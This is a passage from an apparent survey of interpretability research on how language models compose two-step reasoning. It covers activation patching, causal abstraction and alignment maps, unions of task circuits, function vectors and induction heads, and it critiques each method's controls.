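Only the middle row is informative, and even there the stream may carry the city or the answer along with the state. It helps to take the activation from a different source prompt, such as "The governor of the state that contains Oakland is", while the prompt that receives it still asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The source run has to identify California but doesn't need to retrieve Sacramento. If the model answers "Sacramento", it has probably combined California from one run with the request for a capital from the other. If it names California's governor, the patch has carried over the finished answer or the question. To check that the patch doesn't simply disrupt the model, the same test can be run with a source prompt about Houston, which should leave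 the answer as Austin.

A model can also use both routes at once, so the size of the change matters. In an invented example, the logit of Austin minus the logit of Sacramento is 6 for Dallas and −6 for Oakland, a gap of 12 points. Replacing only the representation of Texas lowers the logit difference from 6 to −2, so 8 of the 12 points can pass through the state. Changing the city while holding the representation of Texas fixed lowers it to 2, so 4 points can take a direct route. In a real model, the two effects may not add up to the total, because a backup route can become active when the main one changes.

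### Interchange accuracy and causal abstraction

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. For a prompt about x and a source prompt about x′, the proposed algorithm predicts the answer g(f(x′)) after the swap. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer:

interchange accuracy = (swaps with the predicted answer) / (all swaps)

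Ten cities in ten different states give 90 ordered pairs. If 72 of these swaps produce the predicted capital, interchange accuracy is 80%.

This measure is based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. The Dallas algorithm has one internal variable, the U.S. state. Setting it to California makes the algorithm answer "Sacramento", so the corresponding change inside the network should make the network answer "Sacramento" too.

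The variable need not correspond to a single head or neuron. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. A few of these coordinates stand for the variable, and the swap exchanges only those:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′))

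Here h comes from the Dallas run and h′ from the Oakland run. An optimiser adjusts φ, but not the network, until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. In most studies φ is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the space, so the variable has to occupy a linear subspace of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, which reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store properties in linear subspaces.

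### An alignment map that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the restriction is essential. If φ can be any invertible function, then for swaps of this kind, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that in every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. The network also needs enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

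The Dallas example shows why the theorem holds. Different prompts produce different activations, so φ can distinguish the prompts. The swap combines some coordinates from Dallas with others from Oakland, and this combination may never arise in a normal run. Normal runs don't determine which activation φ⁻¹ should assign to it, so training can make φ⁻¹ assign one that leads the network to output "Sacramento". In that case, the map has learned the capitals and only steers the network to an answer.

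Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using the ring-giving task and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver in the second clause is the first or the second person named. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

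Flexible maps can also remove evidence of where a model stores a variable. In a small network that decides whether two pairs of vectors both match or both differ, the intermediate comparisons were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in earlier ones when the maps were linear, but this difference disappeared when they were nonlinear. The nonlinear maps didn't fit every algorithm in practice. Accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only copies the first vector into its internal variable, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

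The obvious reply is to keep φ linear. In the ring-giving task, this restriction separated models that had learned the task from those that had not. But some information in neural networks appears to be encoded nonlinearly, so a linear map could miss a variable that the model uses. Another reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. The map may be an extreme case of overfitting, and it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. However, Sutter and colleagues measured interchange accuracy on examples they hadn't used for training, so an ordinary held-out set isn't enough protection.

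They compare the problem to an older one with probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property itself, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Partial remedies from that debate also apply here, such as running the same search on a control, like a network with random weights, and reporting how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map. For the Dallas question, it would also help to train φ on some states and test it on others, since φ can't have memorised the capitals of states it wasn't trained on. Patching whole activations, with no learned map, avoids the objection but can't separate the state from anything else in the same activation.

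### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known test of the running example uses features from a transcoder. Because a transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks, not to make swaps succeed, the test is less vulnerable to the objection about alignment maps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced its answer with an attribution graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features both helped activate features that promote "Austin".

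After fixing the groups and their labels, the researchers intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened Texas and Austin but left the general group for capitals largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the general group and Austin but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed the general group, the model continued with something other than a capital.

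For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a matching graph with California in place of Texas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the procedure with other places, and some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention before the answer changed. They suggest that these places fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt had activated.

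The swap shows that Claude's answer can depend on which state it represents, but not that the answer normally depends on this alone. Lindsey and colleagues report that a direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route. Because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress one state and push the other, the swap could have outweighed the direct path even if that path contributes a lot in a normal run. To measure how much each route contributes, they would need to make the replacement at its natural strength, as in the example with 12 points.

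The experiment also doesn't fully rule out the partial-cue explanation, because the Texas features and the general group for capitals both feed the features for "Austin". Repeating the swap with the question about the governor would help to test that explanation. Still, of the experiments on this kind of question, this one comes closest to meeting the definition of composition, because it identifies the intermediate result, changes it and gets the predicted answer.

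Swaps of this kind also work in models that take images as well as text. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, used a version of the Jacobian lens to find directions for concepts in these models. Changing an intermediate concept could redirect the answer to a question that required several reasoning steps. The effects generally grew when they used more directions for each concept. This may mean that the models spread a concept over several directions, but editing more directions also changes more of the state, which could explain part of the growth.

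### Second hops that come too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) gives an influential explanation of why a model that can recall both facts often fails to combine them. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find where a model resolves each hop, and found the two hops in different layers and at different token positions. If the model identifies the bridge entity only in a late layer, the layers that could look up the second fact may already have run.

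Back-patching tests this idea by taking an activation from a later layer and inserting it into an earlier one when the model runs the same prompt again. The layers in between then receive the bridge entity early enough to use it. The intervention corrected some answers the model had previously got wrong.

Back-patching doesn't prove that the model failed because it computed the bridge entity too late. The inserted activation may contain the bridge entity, but it may also contain the beginnings of the answer, and processing either through more layers could help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, prefer an explanation closer to the second, in which the deeper activation strengthens an early, weak recall of the answer.

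### Tasks with and without a visible step

The Dallas experiment covers one question and a few variations. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked how often the intermediate result appears across different tasks. They tested the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on the 12 tasks that remained for it after filtering. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to all token positions of the question and recorded the highest reciprocal rank of the intermediate result.

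How clearly the intermediate result appeared varied greatly by task. When the model had to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly before the translation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director's name appeared before the year. Even similar tasks could differ. In "add a number, then double", the trace depended on whether the number was 10 or 100. Individual items mostly fell at one extreme or the other. In 82% of all items, the highest reciprocal rank of an intermediate result was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

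Accuracy depended little on which pattern a task showed. Across tasks, the strength of the trace accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). In four other models it accounted for 8% to 45%, so the connection is stronger in some models. But the 3-billion-parameter model can answer correctly even when the logit lens detects no trace.

The geometry of the embeddings was a much better predictor of the trace. Let e(x) be the embedding of the input and u(y) the row of the final matrix for the first token of the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a single shift t for each task so that

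e(x) + t ≈ u(g(f(x)))

They fitted the shift on 100 items and measured how closely it pointed to the right answers on the rest. The better a single shift worked for the whole task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across the 12 tasks). A model might therefore compute a relation in one step if training has made it simple enough for a single shift, and compute the intermediate result only when no such shift is available.

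The result held up in the four other models, with r² between 0.61 and 0.75. The geometry of the second step alone was also a fairly good predictor (0.51), but that of the first step had almost no predictive value (0.02). But r² fell to 0.30 when the researchers decoded the states with Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. They suggest that intermediate results may be easier to see in the space that the logit lens uses, but the drop also shows that the label "direct" depends on the decoder. The measure of fit may also have a weakness. All the answers about directors are years, and their rows in the final matrix are probably similar, so one shift could score well without linking any particular film to the right year.

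Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the decoded values affect the answer. They took a state from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, and inserted it into a run in which it was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. Suppose the German run starts from "philosophical", whose opposite is "practical", and the Spanish run from "bogus", whose opposite is "authentic". These are the average changes in the model's scores for each kind of output, with the words as illustrations:

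| Output | What it combines | Change |
|---|---|---|
| auténtico | The original opposite, in Spanish | −0.95 |
| authentisch | The original opposite, in German | −0.40 |
| práctico | The inserted opposite, in Spanish | +0.20 |
| praktisch | The inserted opposite, in German | +0.24 |

Neither run was going to output "práctico", so its increase suggests that the inserted state carried "practical" and that the model then translated it into Spanish. But this increase is much smaller than the decrease for "auténtico", so the patch disrupted the old answer far more than it promoted the new one. The increase for "praktisch" means that the state also carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

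The effects were weaker in tasks about companies and their products. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly transferred the finished answer from the other run, so the model may not use an intermediate number even when one is visible. The effects were generally smaller where the logit lens had found no trace of an intermediate result, which supports the distinction between the two patterns. Such items could still involve an intermediate result that neither test can detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which also combined decoding with interventions, found the compositional pattern consistently across its tasks. The choice of tasks and prompts may explain the difference.

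### Answers that appear before the steps

If a model resolves one hop after another in successive layers, the first bridge entity should become decodable first, then the next, and the answer last. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on questions with two to four hops. They used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions for which the model got the whole and every part right. With Patchscopes, they looked for each entity at the last token of the subject (the counterpart of "Dallas") and at the last token of the question. These are the average layers at which the first bridge entity and the answer first became decodable:

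| Model | Entity and position | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | First bridge, at the subject | 4.35 | 3.60 | 5.37 |
| GPT-J | Answer, at the end of the question | 8.38 | 5.05 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | First bridge, at the subject | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer, at the end of the question | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |

With two hops, the answer came well after the bridge entity. With three hops, it came after the first bridge entity but before the second in both models. With four hops in Llama 3, it came before all the bridge entities, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The four-hop inversion was only 1.4 layers in the unfiltered results, and 0.2 or 0.8 layers, depending on the filter, when the researchers discarded the descriptions least related to the question.

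In Llama 3, the answer sometimes appeared before the first bridge entity even on two-hop questions, although the averages don't show this inversion. Among questions where both entities were decodable at all, it occurred in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

Based on these results, Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They reject the idea that models always work through the hops in order. Part of their argument holds regardless of the details. A state at layer 5 can't influence another position at layer 4, so if an answer is present at the end of the question by layer 4, it can't come from a bridge entity that first forms at the subject in layer 5.

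But the model may not rely on an early answer. "English" is a good guess for a country's official language even before the model has identified the country. The model could produce this answer in an early layer, go through the steps in later ones, and arrive at English again with much more confidence. Liu and colleagues find that the answer becomes much easier to decode at the end of the question in the deeper layers, which is compatible with such a sequence.

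The timing also depends on what Patchscopes can decode. When Llama 3 answered two-hop questions, the subject first became decodable at layer 4.72 on average, slightly after the bridge entity at 4.61. Since the bridge depends on the subject, the model can hardly have identified the bridge first. A likely explanation is that the second run turned a representation of the subject into a description that mentioned the bridge. The measured layers may therefore be poor evidence of when the original run computed either one.

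Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early states affect the answer. They ran the model with random noise added to the subject's embedding, copied single activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the end of the question had more effect than those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, they had much less effect than those at the subject, yet Llama 3 shows the clearest inversion in the averages. The intervention also replaces a whole activation, so even in GPT-J it doesn't separate the effect of the early answer from that of other information in the activation.

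These results are evidence against strictly ordered composition, in which every intermediate result must become visible before anything that depends on it. They don't refute the weaker claim that the model computes bridge entities and uses them. The early answer could be a partial cue that adds to the result of a stepwise computation. Attention can't carry information from later tokens to earlier ones, so a guess at the last token can't have influenced what the model computed at the subject. A direct test would swap the first bridge entity on questions that show inversion and check whether the final answer changes to match.

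Evidence from two-hop questions still suggests some order among the steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much individual attention heads in GPT-2 Large affected the bridge entity and the final answer in 100 cases. Heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly affected the answer, although many affected both. Because the study measured causal effects rather than decoding, it avoids the main weakness of the timing results. But it covers only two hops in a small model from 2019, not the longer chains where inversion is most common.

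Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model uses an intermediate result by changing what the model knows. If a model uses the same stored fact to answer a direct question and a two-hop question, replacing that fact should change both answers. With ROME, a standard editing method, GPT-2 XL answered according to the new fact on 61.5% of direct questions but only 17.8% of two-hop questions. Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on the new fact alone, changing only the components in the two-hop question's circuit. Accuracy rose to 73.9% on direct questions and 64.8% on two-hop questions, compared with 52.9% and 42.0% when the same kind of training could change the whole model. Evidently, using a fact in a longer chain requires more than the components that researchers edit to change an isolated answer.

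## Combining the circuits of simple tasks to do a harder one

If a skill consists of simpler parts, a model reduced to those parts should still have the skill. A researcher can test this by combining the circuits for f and g, ablating everything else and asking the composite question. For the Dallas question, this would leave only the components that find a city's state and those that find a state's capital. If the model still answered "Austin", these components would be enough to produce the answer, whereas ablating a circuit only shows that the model needs it. But the model might not be composing the two steps, because the components that retrieve facts about Dallas may also retrieve a stored link to Austin.

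### The union of two masks

We can write a circuit as a mask m, with 1 for each unit it keeps and 0 for each unit the researcher ablates. The union of two circuits keeps every unit that either circuit keeps:

m(i) = 1 if m₁(i) = 1 or m₂(i) = 1, and 0 otherwise

With five units, the masks 11000 and 01100 have the union 11100.

The remaining units need a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero for both tasks, while mean ablation uses averages that differ by task. Each task's averages carry information its prompts share, for example that they all ask for a state, so the same union can behave differently with f's averages than with g's.

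The result can also depend on whether the circuits are made of components, neurons or edges. A union of components or neurons keeps all the connections between them, including those from f's circuit to g's, while a union of edges keeps only the connections that f or g uses on its own. Neither task alone needs an edge that carries Texas from the components that identify the state to those that look up a capital. An edge union may therefore lack the connection that composition requires, and could fail even if the model composes.

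A union also does not specify an order of operations, because joining f to g gives the same mask as joining g to f. Any order has to come from the prompt and the arrangement of the model's layers.

### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations from a dataset that Hupkes and colleagues had designed to test compositionality. The model has an encoder, which reads the instruction and the string, and a decoder, which writes the result. Six of the operations take a single string:

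| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four join two strings in either order or delete one of them. The training data also contained nested instructions, which apply one operation to the result of another. After training, the model got 94–100% of items right on the single-string operations and 83–100% on the others.

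The researchers used mean ablation to learn a mask over individual neurons for each operation. They measured faithfulness as 1 minus a normalised distance between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, so a score of 1 means the distributions are identical. Every circuit scored at least 0.90 on its own operation. The search was also stable, since five runs with different random seeds found the same circuit for one of the joining operations.

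The copy circuit is the smallest, with about 13% of the activations, and the other circuits contain most of it. The repeat circuit can copy with 90% accuracy, and the echo circuit with 83%. We would expect this if echoing and repeating both used a copying sub-circuit. But the copy circuit can't do the repeat task, although repeating a string is copying it twice. The other circuits might also contain most of the copy circuit because they all use general machinery for moving tokens from input to output.

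A circuit can look more versatile than it is when different operations produce similar outputs. On the swap task, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 over the whole output. Swapping changes only the first and last tokens, so a circuit that copies still gets the middle right. When Mondorf and colleagues counted only the positions where the two operations require different tokens, the copy circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.01.

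Here too, overlap predicted transfer poorly. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift have Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42 with one another, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs. About 60% of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. Yet these circuits did worse on other operations than the echo and repeat circuits did on copying.

### Repeat and reverse do not make echo

To test combinations, the researchers joined pairs of masks, used the first task's averages for the remaining neurons, and measured accuracy on the six single-string operations. Some unions could do an operation that neither circuit could do well alone, while others lost an ability that one of the circuits had:

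| Union | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat and reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap and reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap and repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| repeat and reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap and repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse and echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The 78% on echo is the most striking result, but it can't come from applying one operation to the output of the other. Echo adds one token to the string, while reversing leaves the length unchanged and repeating doubles it, so no sequence of these two operations can turn four tokens into five. Shift has the same problem. Swapping and reversing A B C D, in any order and any number of times, gives only A B C D, D B C A, D C B A and A C B D, but shift requires B C D A.

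A more likely explanation is that the union recovers an ability the full model already has. The model gets 99.9% of echo items right, and the prompt still contains the instruction "echo". Together, the repeat and reverse circuits may include enough of the neurons that the model uses for echo. The averages may also contribute, because the repeat circuit alone fixes the ablated neurons at their average values for repeat prompts, which could push the model towards writing the string twice. Adding the reverse circuit lets many of these neurons respond to the instruction in the prompt. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added neurons shift the activations towards a region where the model can perform one of its operations.

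To test whether the reverse circuit contributes anything specific, the researchers would have to add an equally large random set of neurons to the repeat circuit. They report no such control. If random neurons also raised accuracy on echo to about 78%, the result would show only that the repeat circuit was too small for the task. The last two rows of the table are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a larger circuit does not always do better, but they don't show how well a random addition would do on echo. The random neurons should come from the same layers and modules as the reverse circuit. In the copy circuit, for example, most of the decoder's surviving activations are in the attention heads that read from the encoder, so neurons drawn from the whole model would be a poor match.

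Mondorf and colleagues take the results as a sign of some modularity, a weaker claim than composition. Nested instructions would allow a more direct test. Given the sequence A B C D, shifting and then swapping gives A C D B, while swapping and then shifting gives B C A D. If the union of the swap and shift circuits gave the right answer to both instructions, its neurons would be enough for both steps in either order. Researchers would still have to show that one step uses the other's result.

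### Arithmetic in two steps

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose a task that does have the form g(f(x)). In a problem such as (61 − 45) × 45, the model must add or subtract, then multiply or divide. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia-1.4B.

Before fine-tuning, the model solved 47% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100, and 40% of multiplications and divisions, but only 0.9% of the two-step problems. Chaining the two skills with independent errors would give roughly 0.47 × 0.40 = 19%, though the second step may involve harder numbers than the separate task did. The full model contains both circuits and the rest of the network, so having the circuits was evidently not enough for it to solve two-step problems reliably.

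The researchers compared the union of the two arithmetic circuits with the circuit for the two-step task. They counted how many of the highest-scoring edges each pair of circuits had in common:

| Comparison | Top 100 edges | Top 500 edges | Top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

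They conclude that the union approximates the circuit for the two-step task. But the top row compares a union with a single circuit, while the controls compare two single circuits. A fairer control would join the addition circuit to the sequence circuit and compare that union with the two-step circuit. Comparing each arithmetic circuit separately with the two-step circuit would also help, because the multiplication circuit alone might account for most of the 69 edges.

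The corrupted prompts are a more serious problem. In both examples that Wang, Hu and colleagues give for the two-step task, only the last number changes, as when (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88. The result of 43 − 7 is the same in both prompts, so an edge that carries only this result gets an EAP-IG score of zero. If all the pairs follow this pattern, the circuit may leave out the subtraction and its connection to the multiplication, which a test of composition should examine.

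The union also had a practical use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, whose capacity depends on a number called their rank. The researchers' version, CircuitLoRA, gives a higher rank to the five layers where a circuit's edges change most during fine-tuning. These are the accuracies on the two-step task:

| Method | How it chooses the five layers | Accuracy |
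|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 everywhere | None chosen | 64.7% |
| CircuitLoRA | Circuit of the two-step task | 67.2% |
| CircuitLoRA | Union of the two arithmetic circuits | 65.5% |
| Same ranks as CircuitLoRA | At random | 62.3% |

The union gained 3.2 points over random layers, about two thirds of the 4.9 points gained with the two-step circuit. This suggests that the circuits of the separate tasks can help identify which layers need more capacity for the combined task. But five layers out of 24 is a coarse selection, and the rest of the model stays active during training. Wang, Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the union alone can solve the two-step problems.

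### Thirty-nine circuits in a speech model

Joining many circuits creates problems that joining two may not. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) used recordings of syllables made of one vowel and one consonant to find 39 circuits in HuBERT, a transformer for speech. Each circuit detects a single vowel or consonant. The circuits are masks over both weights and edges, a kind that *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) had already applied to speech.

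Plain unions performed much worse than the separate circuits, for two reasons. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the union behaved like the denser one. A weight that one circuit needed could also interfere with another. To reduce the imbalance, Wei and colleagues multiplied each circuit's mask in each weight matrix by

scale = t / d

where d is the fraction of entries the circuit keeps there and t is the geometric mean of these fractions across the circuits. If two circuits keep 2% and 18%, then t = √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06, and the scales are 3 and 1/3.

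They joined the masks one matrix at a time to limit interference, and accepted each step only if every circuit's F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) stayed within 0.02 of its score when run alone. They merged circuits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and recorded which circuits shared each matrix so that a failed merge later on didn't undo earlier sharing. With all 15 vowels merged, accuracy at naming the vowel was 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for the separate circuits and 86.4% for the full HuBERT model.

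For whole syllables, the merged vowel and consonant circuits reached 64.8%, compared with 66.0% without merging. All the circuits share only 30.3% of the matrices. The 99.5% that Wei and colleagues report as shared also includes matrices that only some of the circuits share.

No single circuit could name a syllable, so the combined system has a new capability. But most of the combining happens outside the joined circuits. Another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and a fixed template puts the two sounds in that order. The 66.0% result doesn't require shared weights, so sharing can't be the source of the new capability. The vowel detector also doesn't use the consonant detector's result, as g would have to use f's. The experiment shows that many circuits can share weights with little loss in performance, although the scaling means the merged system is no longer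 strictly part of the original HuBERT.

Wei and colleagues report that joining two GPT-2 circuits found for different tasks largely preserved performance on both. The circuits came from Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. This is a useful check on whether the circuits interfere with each other, but a test of composition needs a task that requires both skills.

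### Adding function vectors

Instead of joining circuits, researchers can try to add the signals that tell a model which task to perform. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J prompts with examples of a task, averaged the outputs of ten attention heads, and added these averages together:

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t)

Here ā(h, t) is the average output of head h on prompts for task t, and v(t) is the task's function vector. Adding v(t) to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, can make the model perform the task without examples. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only items the model could answer when given examples.

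To test combinations, the researchers used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They built a vector for naming the capital of the last country from three others:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The subtraction is meant to remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". An advantage of this design is that the correct answer, "Paris", differs from the answer each of the three original vectors should produce: "France" for copying the last item, "Italy" for copying the first, and "Rome" for naming the capital of the first.

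The results varied widely. In the table, "own vector" means one taken directly from examples of the combined task.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Own vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
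| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Todd and colleagues suggest that the combinations work when one mechanism selects a word and another transforms it. The capitals result fits this idea, and has the form g(f(x)) if f picks the last country and g finds its capital. Translation into French has the same structure, but the combined vector nearly always failed at it. Function vectors also seem to trigger computation in later layers rather than perform it, since adding them in late layers has much less effect. A successful sum therefore shows that the model can respond to two parts of an instruction together, but not how it carries out the steps.

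A plain sum of two vectors can work to some extent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, trained vectors for Llama 3 8B on ten examples per task, then added the vector for a word's opposite or synonym to the one for translation. They compared the sum with a vector trained directly on the combined task, counting exact matches:

| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
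|---|---|---|
| Opposite, in French | 32% | 55% |
| Opposite, in German | 24% | 55% |
| Synonym, in French | 64% | 77% |
| Synonym, in German | 60% | 78% |

The synonym results are weak evidence of composition. The synonym vector alone scored only 35%, yet the sum of the synonym and translation vectors scored 64% on French synonyms. A direct translation may often count as correct in this task, because a word and its synonym can have the same translation. The translation vector alone might therefore score well, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report its score. The results for opposites are better evidence, since a direct translation should usually be wrong there.

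Adding vectors can also produce a mixture of two tasks instead of a sequence. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) blended the vectors for translation into German and into Italian, also in Llama 3 8B. The German and Italian words were usually the model's two most likely answers. For "opposite, in French", a mixture would favour the English opposite and the French translation of the original word, while composition should favour the French opposite. Researchers should therefore report the probabilities of all three answers to distinguish a mixture from composition.

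A single vector may also be unable to represent some tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests a task that combines an operation with its inverse, in which the model must make lowercase letters uppercase and uppercase letters lowercase. With an injected vector, the model produced the right letter but not reliably the right case. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), weighted sums of vectors represent spatial relations that had no trained vector of their own. The weights come from one example pair of objects, so the sum blends several relations instead of applying one after another.

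Researchers have also added together changes to a model's weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recombined weight vectors can implement new functions, much as Todd and colleagues' sums of activations do. But the result can depend on the prompt's format. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) merged fine-tuned models and measured how far the combined effect departed from a simple sum. The departure was 6.9 percentage points on code prompts, but 0.3 when the same prompts were in the format used for fine-tuning and 12.5 in an unfamiliar chat format. A combination that works or fails in one format therefore needs testing in others.

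### Controls for a successful union

Suppose a researcher joins the circuits of f and g, ablates the rest of the model, and the union answers "Austin". These controls would help to establish whether it does so by composition:

| Control | Result that would support composition |
|---|---|
| Test each circuit alone on the composite question | Both fail |
| Add a random set of equal size and make-up to f's circuit, in place of g's | It fails |
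| Add the circuit of an unrelated task with the same answer format | It fails |
| Repeat the test with g's averages, then with averages over unrelated prompts | The union still succeeds |
| Cut only the connections from f's circuit to g's | The composite task fails; f and g still work |
| Replace Texas with California inside the union | The answer becomes Sacramento |
| Ablate the union in the full model | The composite task fails; unrelated tasks suffer much less |

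The swap of Texas for California is essential because a union, like the models that Khandelwal and Pavlick studied, might answer without a detectable intermediate result. Cutting the connections is just as important because it tests whether the circuits work as a chain or side by side. The last control can follow the example of Yu and colleagues, whose circuit for the ring-giving task in GPT-2 Small chose the right name every time, while the rest of the network was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names.

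If the union fails, the researcher can add the connections between the two circuits that the composite task uses but neither simple task does. If the union then succeeds, and adding the same number of random connections doesn't help, the model probably combines the two circuits through those links to do the harder task. If it still fails, the model may apply g in different layers when it answers the composite question than when it applies g alone, as the small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained does.

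## Whether complex skills form out of earlier ones during training

A trained model may answer the Dallas question by composing two steps without ever having learned them as separate skills. Researchers have to study the model during training to find out whether the harder skill formed from easier ones.

One way to test whether a composite skill grew out of a simpler skill f is to follow circuits across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If it did, the circuit for f should appear first and later become part of the circuit for the composite skill. Order alone is weak evidence, because easy skills usually appear before hard ones whether or not the hard ones use them. Researchers can also intervene in training, either by blocking the circuit for f to see whether the composite skill is delayed, or by supplying that circuit ready-made to see whether the skill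 appears sooner.

| Relation between part and whole | Order at checkpoints | Whole, if researchers block the part | Whole, if researchers supply the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grows out of the part | Part first | Late or absent | Sooner |
| The two develop together and need each other | Same time | Late or absent | Sooner |
| Both depend on some other change | Same time | On time | No sooner |
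| No relation, but the part is easier | Part first | On time | No sooner |

Each design leaves two pairs of rows indistinguishable, so a claim about how a skill formed needs evidence from both designs. Blocking also needs a control, because almost any interference with training slows it down.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known claim of this kind links in-context learning to induction heads, which complete a repeated pattern by copying. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the rise.

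Olsson and colleagues point out that a third change could explain why the two coincide. The model may first learn at this point to pass results from one layer to another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem to coincide.

They therefore supplied a part. An induction head has to find a token by what came before it, and normally relies on an earlier head for that information. In the altered architecture, each head could mix the key k(j) at position j with the key at the previous position:

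new key(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

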